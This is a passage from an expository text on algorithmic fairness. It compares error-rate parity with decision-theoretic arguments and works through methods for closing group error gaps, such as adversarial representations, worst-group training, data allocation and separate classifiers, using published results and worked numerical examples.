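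The lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and 40% in the second. It has applied one cutoff to accurate estimates, so it meets the standard set by the argument from risk distributions. Matching on scores could not reveal a problem either, because the two groups have no scores in common. But the second group's applicants are no less creditworthy. More of its creditworthy applicants are refused because nobody collected information that would distinguish them from the others in their group.

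Corbett-Davies and Goel accept part of this. They write that, apart from its average, the shape of a risk distribution depends entirely on which features the model uses. They add that designers usually have little room to change the shape because the available data limit which features they can use. A defender of accuracy parity can answer that the available data also depend on choices, such as which records a lender buys or which patients a hospital tests. On this view, an error gap is useful because it shows where better information is most needed.

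The label is also a choice. Risk scores for reoffending usually predict arrests, so the distribution of "risk" partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this a serious problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less distortion. Reweighting can't detect the distortion, because both sides of the comparison use the same records.

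Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute to Moritz Hardt and colleagues the further argument that requiring equal false positive rates gives designers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. They respond that the degraded Broward County model achieved equal rates with worse data. That is a strong objection to using false positive rates, but it has less force against a measure that weights each mistake by its harm, because throwing away information can never reduce the expected harm of the best decision. Total error is such a measure only when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which may be roughly true for a loan but is badly wrong for diabetes screening.

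Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, try to measure how much group parity worsens decisions about individuals. They calculate the share of people for whom a classifier's decision differs from that of a single cutoff applied to everyone's true probability of the outcome. In their experiments, stronger group fairness constraints often increased this share. They also warn that parity between races could leave women of the advantaged race worse off.

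True probabilities are rarely known, so for real datasets Biswas and colleagues used the predictions of a model trained on all the features instead. This makes the available features the standard of fairness, which the other side disputes. Biswas and colleagues say that the measure needs objective outcomes and a representative sample. They consider group criteria more relevant where the law or another authority has identified the groups that need protection.

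### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither defends a gap that comes from misleading labels, from ignoring useful information the designer already has, or from a score that means different things for different groups. Accuracy parity also doesn't require separate cutoffs, so someone who objects to the diabetes gap can agree that doctors should not withhold tests from high-risk Asian patients to make error rates equal.

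They disagree about the gap that remains when the labels are sound, the scores are calibrated in each group, and the model uses all the recorded information. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying an existing pattern. They acknowledge that past discrimination may have produced the pattern and that policymakers may want to change it. But they judge a decision rule by its effects on people, and don't value equal error rates for their own sake.

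Defenders of accuracy parity think that how errors are distributed between groups matters in itself, even if each decision is the best anyone could make with the available information. The lender in the example may have no better way to treat today's applicants, but it can still be responsible for building a system that works well for one group and poorly for another, and for using it before the information improved. Pfohl and colleagues assume for their analysis that the goal is accurate prediction for every group, and leave open whether that goal is right.

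## Ways to reduce the gap and what they cost

An error gap can shrink because a classifier makes fewer mistakes about the group with the higher error rate, or because it makes more mistakes about the other group. The gap alone doesn't show which happened, so evaluators need both groups' error rates before and after any change.

Each remedy works only on some causes of the gap. Better features address a difference in noise between groups, a more flexible model addresses a difference in bias, and more data addresses a difference in variance. Developers who can't easily get these often try to change the features they already have.

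### Hiding group membership

One way to lower the total variation bound is to use adversarial training to produce a representation that hides the group, and then train a classifier on it. This targets feature shift, but it has a cost when the groups' base rates differ. For any classifier that uses a representation Z, Zhao and Gordon prove that

Err_0 + Err_1 ≥ |p_0 − p_1| − TV(Z_0, Z_1)

where Z_0 and Z_1 are the groups' distributions on the representation.

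The proof uses the groups' selection rates to bound the difference between their base rates, p_0 and p_1. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through mistakes, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. The two selection rates differ by at most TV(Z_0, Z_1). By the triangle inequality, |p_0 − p_1| is therefore at most Err_0 + TV(Z_0, Z_1) + Err_1.

If the representation completely hides group membership, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. More data does not lower this bound. The overall error rate can still be low, because most of the errors may fall on a small minority group.

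Zhao and Gordon tested the approach on the Adult dataset, where the base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. They trained a neural network to predict income and an adversary to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer, and gradually increased the weight on defeating the adversary. The table also includes each group's error rate, calculated from the sum and the gap.

| Weight on defeating the adversary | Selection-rate gap | Error gap | Sum of error rates | Men's error | Women's error |
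|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.115 | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.116 | 0.278 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.106 | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.106 | 0.295 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.360 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The selection-rate gap almost disappeared, but the error gap hardly changed and both groups' error rates rose. At a weight of 1, the error gap fell slightly, but only because women's error rate rose by a percentage point while men's stayed about the same.

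The theorem shows that some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, but not how much. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version with the selection-rate gap in place of the distance. At a weight of 50, this version requires the error rates to sum to at least 0.169, less than half the actual sum of 0.360.

Zhao and Gordon attribute the persistent error gap to label noise and to differences between the groups' optimal decisions, the two other terms in their Error Decomposition Theorem. Chi and colleagues add that hiding the group can make both terms larger. If two groups have the same distribution on a representation but different base rates, the chance of a positive label given the representation must differ between them, so hiding group membership has turned feature shift into a difference in label rules. The bound that adds this difference to the total variation distance can't fall below the difference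 in base rates. On Adult, the difference in base rates is 0.197, which is larger than the gap Zhao and Gordon started with.

The merged blood test results are a more extreme case. When the groups are the same size, the best classifier on these results predicts 0 for everyone, so hiding the group raises the gap from 0.03 to 0.21.

### Aligning the groups within each label

Zhao and colleagues learn a representation that hides group membership only among people with the same true label, using one adversary for label 1 and another for label 0. If neither adversary can tell the groups apart, every classifier trained on the representation satisfies equalised odds. Selection rates can still differ by as much as the base rates do, so the lower limit on the summed error no longer forces any mistakes.

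Equalised odds still leaves an error gap of |p_0 − p_1| × |FPR − FNR|. To reduce it, Zhao and colleagues also train the classifier to minimise the sum of its false positive and false negative rates instead of its total error. Only a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so minimising total error keeps the false positive rate low by letting the false negative rate rise. Weighting the two rates equally tends to bring them closer together but doesn't guarantee that they will be equal.

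On Adult, the error gap fell to almost 0 at the highest weight on alignment. It stayed at around 0.12 for all the other methods, including one with the same two adversaries but ordinary training for the classifier. Aligning the representations therefore closed the gap only when combined with the change in how the classifier's mistakes were weighted. Closing the gap also raised the summed error. On COMPAS, where 47% of defendants have a positive label, the method also reduced the gap, and it lost less accuracy than the alternatives.

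Closing the gap in total error can raise the error for both groups. In a made-up example with Adult's base rates, if both groups have a false negative rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the total error is 0.19 for men and 0.10 for women. If the false negative and false positive rates both become 0.2, the total error is 0.20 for both groups, which is slightly higher than before for men and twice as high for women.

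High earners of both sexes are better off, since the classifier now misses 20% of them instead of 50%. For men, the change reduces total harm if missing a high earner is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a false positive. For women, fewer of whom are high earners, the threshold is about 3.9 times.

When the outcome is a number, it has too many possible values to train a separate adversary for each, so Chi and colleagues use a single adversary that also sees the true outcome. In their CENET method, the adversary predicts the group. In WassersteinNet, the adversary is used to estimate a Wasserstein distance between the groups. They tested both methods on data about income, reoffending, local crime rates, law students and medical insurance costs, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

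Chi and colleagues' methods gave the best combinations of high accuracy and a small gap on four of the five datasets. On the law school data, the gap fell only with a large loss of accuracy. They suspect that the features there are much noisier for one group, which alignment can't fix.

WassersteinNet was more dependable than CENET. As the weight on alignment rose, CENET failed to reduce the gap on the income, crime and insurance data, and it also lost considerable accuracy on the income and crime data. Chi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Developers can detect such instability by repeating the training with different random seeds and checking whether the gap and the accuracy vary widely.

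### How much predictive signal fair features can keep

Matsui Smola and Smola consider features that carry no information about the group, either overall or within each label. Any classifier that uses only such features would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds. They prove that if the base rates differ, these features also carry no information about the label.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the proof needs one identity. Write s_g for group g's selection rate and TPR_g for its true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR_g. Then

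s_0 − s_1 = p_0(TPR_0 − TPR_1) + (1 − p_0)(FPR_0 − FPR_1) + (p_0 − p_1)(TPR_1 − FPR_1)

Demographic parity makes the left side zero, and equalised odds makes the first two terms on the right zero, so under both constraints the last term must be zero too. Since the base rates differ, TPR_1 must equal FPR_1, which means the classifier selects people with positive labels at the same rate as people with negative ones.

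Features that hide the group only partly can keep some predictive signal. For a yes-or-no classifier, Matsui Smola and Smola measure this signal by the difference between the true and false positive rates, and show that in each group

|TPR_g − FPR_g| ≤ (selection-rate gap + equalised odds gap) / |p_0 − p_1|

For example, with Adult's base rates, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 must have gaps that sum to at least 0.10.

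A classifier can reach this limit exactly, up to a point. One way is to take a classifier that satisfies equalised odds and give a random share of people the same decision regardless of their features. This shrinks the signal and the selection-rate gap in proportion. Matsui Smola and Smola choose separate randomized score cutoffs for each group to find the best available combinations, so applying their rule requires knowing a person's group.

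On Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data, these rules reached the limit at every level of signal up to the maximum that equalised odds allows. Three common types of fair representation mostly fell well short of the limit. Developers who use these representations may therefore lose more signal than their level of fairness requires, but they may not be allowed to use separate cutoffs instead.

The impossibility result does not apply to accuracy parity, which an informative classifier can satisfy even when the base rates differ.

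### Training for the group with the highest error

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which can produce a classifier that mainly fits the majority group. Developers can instead minimize the larger of the two groups' error rates. *To Split or Not to Split* does this by giving the groups weights w and 1 − w, finding the classifier with the lowest weighted error, and searching for the w that makes this lowest error as high as possible. The resulting classifier is still group-blind because only the training requires group membership.

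In the version of the three-cell example where the label rules differ in the middle cell, a classifier that predicts 0 there has error rates of 0.21 for group 0 and 0.33 for group 1. If it predicts 1 for a random two-thirds of the people in that cell, both error rates are 0.25, and no group-blind classifier has a lower maximum error rate. This change lowers group 1's error rate by 8 percentage points and raises group 0's by 4. If random decisions are unacceptable, the best choice is to predict 1 for everyone in the cell, which gives error rates of 0.27 for group 0 and 0.21 for group 1.

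In the original example, where the groups share a label rule, the classifier is already the best possible one for both groups, so worst-group training would leave it and its gap of 0.03 unchanged. This is an advantage if the aim is to help the group with more errors, but it doesn't produce parity. The method can also leave mistakes uncorrected at feature values that occur only in the group with the lower error, because they don't affect the maximum of the two error rates. When several classifiers have the same maximum, the developer should pick the one with the lowest error for the other group.

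The result of worst-group training depends heavily on how error is measured. On Adult, men have the higher total error, so worst-group training would focus on improving predictions for men. But Chen and colleagues' random forest missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. *To Split or Not to Split* also considers measuring a group's error by the larger of its false positive and false negative rates, and by that measure women are worse served.

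A related method, bounded group loss, requires every group's error to stay below a chosen level. Chi and colleagues found that it reduced the gap somewhat, but less than their own methods did.

### Collecting more data from one group

A developer who can afford a fixed number of new observations has to decide how many should come from each group. Fallah and colleagues derive a rule for linear models that predict a number. The designer first chooses a weight λ for group 0's error and 1 − λ for group 1's. If the designer already knows how the features vary in each group, the recommended ratio is approximately

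n_0/n_1 = [λσ_0 / ((1 − λ)σ_1)] × √(T_0/T_1)

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the noise in group g's outcomes, and T_g measures how widely its features vary compared with the weighted average for both groups. It resembles Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934 for dividing a survey sample among parts of a population.

If the weights are equal, the features vary equally, and group 0's outcomes have twice the standard deviation, the designer should collect twice as much data from group 0 as from the other group. With 3,000 observations, the bound used to derive this rule gives about 10% less estimation error for 2,000 from group 0 and 1,000 from the other than for an even split. The gain is modest because each extra observation from one group means one fewer from the other.

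Sampling more people from a group does not necessarily give their errors more weight. In the example with different label rules, adding records from group 1 would change the prediction in the middle cell once the group made up more than a third of the sample. But if the developer then reweighted the data to match a population that is only 20% group 1, even thousands of extra records would not change the prediction. If a learning curve has flattened well above zero, more records of the same kind probably won't help.

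Estimation error can change each group's error by much more than it raises the weighted average, because when one rises and the other falls, the changes nearly cancel in the average. Fallah and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with large samples, each group has close to a 50% chance of a lower error under the estimated model than under the intended one. The two groups' errors can't both fall, so almost always one falls and the other rises. A gap that narrows after a single retraining may therefore be due to chance.

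Data without outcomes can also help. A lender may know the characteristics of every applicant but the repayment record of only a few borrowers. Fallah and colleagues show that the lender should use all the applications to estimate how these characteristics vary, and the borrowers' records to estimate how the characteristics predict repayment.

### Giving the classifier group membership

If the label rules differ between groups, a classifier that knows the group can use the right rule for each. In the example where the rules differ in the middle cell, separate classifiers have an error of 0.21 for both groups, compared with 0.25 for the best group-blind classifier.

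*To Split or Not to Split* studies how much the worse-served group gains from such a change. The gain is the highest group loss under the best group-blind classifier minus the highest group loss under separate classifiers. With unlimited data it is never negative. The researchers measure loss as the difference between a predicted probability and the true one, so label noise doesn't count. They prove that

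gain ≤ √(1 − TV(P_0, P_1)) × D

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the label rules, averaged over whichever group gives the smaller value. The gain is therefore small if the label rules are similar. It is also small if the groups hardly overlap, since a flexible group-blind classifier can then infer the group from the features. With a total variation distance of 0.95, the gain is at most 0.22 even if the label rules are opposites. Withholding race from a model that reads chest X-rays may thus have little effect on its predictions.

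A simple model may be unable to use the information in the features. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −5 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. The label is 1 when the feature is above −5 in group 0 or below 5 in group 1, and 0 otherwise. Any classifier with a single threshold misclassifies at least half of one group, but one that predicts 1 between −5 and 5 is almost always right for both groups.

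The researchers compared separate and group-blind classifiers on 40 public datasets with at least 8,000 records per group. They divided each dataset by its first yes-or-no feature, so the groups weren't always demographic. Separate classifiers brought little benefit when the best classifiers for the two groups were similar. The benefit was large on two datasets where the groups had similar features but different best classifiers. Where both the features and the best classifiers differed, logistic regression always gained noticeably from separate classifiers, but decision trees, which are more flexible, sometimes gained little.

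With limited data, separate models can be worse for a small group than a shared model. Suppose both groups have a 0.4 chance of a positive label in the middle cell, and the training sample there contains 12 people from group 0 and three from group 1. A classifier that follows the majority of all 15 labels makes the wrong choice in about 21% of samples. One that uses only the three labels from group 1 makes the wrong choice in about 35%.

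The theory doesn't give a minimum group size. *To Split or Not to Split* derives limits on the gain from splitting that include an allowance for sampling error. For a linear rule with nine features, this allowance exceeds 1 when the smaller group has 1,000 people and is still about 0.21 when it has 100,000. A compromise is to add group membership as a feature and let the groups share all the other coefficients. This needs much less data, but it only works if the groups' label rules differ in a simple way.

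*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) uses two conditions to check whether separate models are worthwhile. For each group, its own model must be at least as accurate as a single model for everyone and as any other group's model. This check requires data that wasn't used for training, because a small group's model can look more accurate on its training data than it really is. The risk is greatest when groups are defined by combinations such as race, sex and age, since each group may then have very few members.

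Their own method doesn't need demographic data. It learns how to divide people into groups from their features while training a model for each group. Its predictions depend only on the features, so it is still group-blind in the sense used here and can't do better than 0.25 for both groups in the example. A guarantee for the groups it has learned also doesn't necessarily hold for men and women.

### The case for withholding group membership

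Besides the legal and policy reasons for leaving out the protected attribute, there is a statistical one. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, point out that models with nearly the same accuracy can make very different decisions. Across several datasets, models without the attribute were almost as accurate as models with it, and their selection rates differed less between groups. The same was true of a logistic regression model for assigning unemployed people to job training.

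Yes-or-no decisions can turn a small difference in probabilities into a large difference in selection rates. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a 49% chance of a positive label, everyone in group 1 has a 51% chance, and there are no other features. The most accurate classifier that uses group membership selects everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. If the groups are equally large, a group-blind classifier that selects everyone is only one percentage point less accurate overall.

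However, this argument concerns selection rates, and withholding the attribute widens the error gap here. The classifier that uses the group misclassifies 49% of each group, while the group-blind one misclassifies 51% of group 0 and 49% of group 1. Höltgen and Oliver's results therefore don't show that withholding the attribute reduces error gaps, though they do show that including it may improve accuracy only a little.

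The case for including the attribute is strongest when the gain is large and the decision helps the people selected, as in the diabetes example, where a model that ignored race underestimated Asian patients' risk. Höltgen and Oliver ask developers who use a protected attribute to justify it clearly. A reduction in the worse-served group's error would be a reasonable justification if it is measured on new data and exceeds the margin of error. If the reduction is smaller, the attribute may widen the difference in selection rates for no real benefit.

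### Helping one group or only harming the other

The next table compares ways to close the gap in the three-cell example. The first four rows use the original version, where the groups share a label rule, and the last three use the version where their rules differ in the middle cell.

| Classifier | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rule: best possible predictions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
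| Shared rule: best group-blind classifier with parity | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Shared rule: deliberate extra errors for group 0 only | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Shared rule: new information that halves the error in cell 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Different rules: prediction of 0 in the middle cell | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Different rules: worst-group training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Different rules: separate classifiers | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

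With a shared label rule, a group-blind classifier can reach parity with the least added error by predicting 1 for a random eighth of the people in the first cell. That prediction is usually wrong, and group 0 has more members in the cell, so its error rate rises faster than group 1's until both reach 0.26. Both groups are worse off. A classifier that knows the group can confine the extra errors to group 0, but this does not help group 1. Philosophers call such changes levelling down.

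Fallah and colleagues say that one model dominates another if its error is no higher for either group, its gap is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly lower. In the version with different rules, separate classifiers dominate both alternatives. With a shared rule, the parity classifier at 0.26 does not dominate the original, and the original does not dominate the parity classifier because the parity classifier has a smaller gap. A developer who reports that no other model dominates theirs has therefore not shown that their model helps anyone.

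Developers can find out in advance which situation they face by training the best shared model for each group and comparing both groups' errors under each model. If each group has a lower error than the other under its own best model, as in the version with different rules, a model in between trades one group's errors for the other's. If the same group has the higher error under both models, as in the original version, its own best model already gives it the lowest error that the features and the type of model allow. From there, closing the gap means raising the other group's error.

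The Adult dataset may be a case of the second kind. Chen and colleagues give two estimates of the lowest achievable error. If the higher one is right, no method using the same features can bring men's error down to women's current level, so equal error rates would require more mistakes about women.

Matsui Smola and Smola found a similar pattern for equalised odds. They randomly split each of their three datasets ten times. In all 30 cases, the best rule with exact equalised odds kept as much signal for the harder-to-predict group as any score cutoff could. Relaxing the requirement increased the signal only for the other group, so enforcing it exactly made predictions less informative for that group without improving on the harder group's own best cutoff.

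New information can lower both groups' error rates and close the gap. In the original example, the classifier is wrong about 20% of people in the third cell, which contains half of group 1 but only a fifth of group 0. If a further test halved that error, the error rate would fall from 0.24 to 0.19 in group 1 and from 0.21 to 0.19 in group 0. A test that halved the error in the middle cell would lower the error rates further, to 0.18 in group 1 and 0.15 in group 0, but the gap would remain 0.03.
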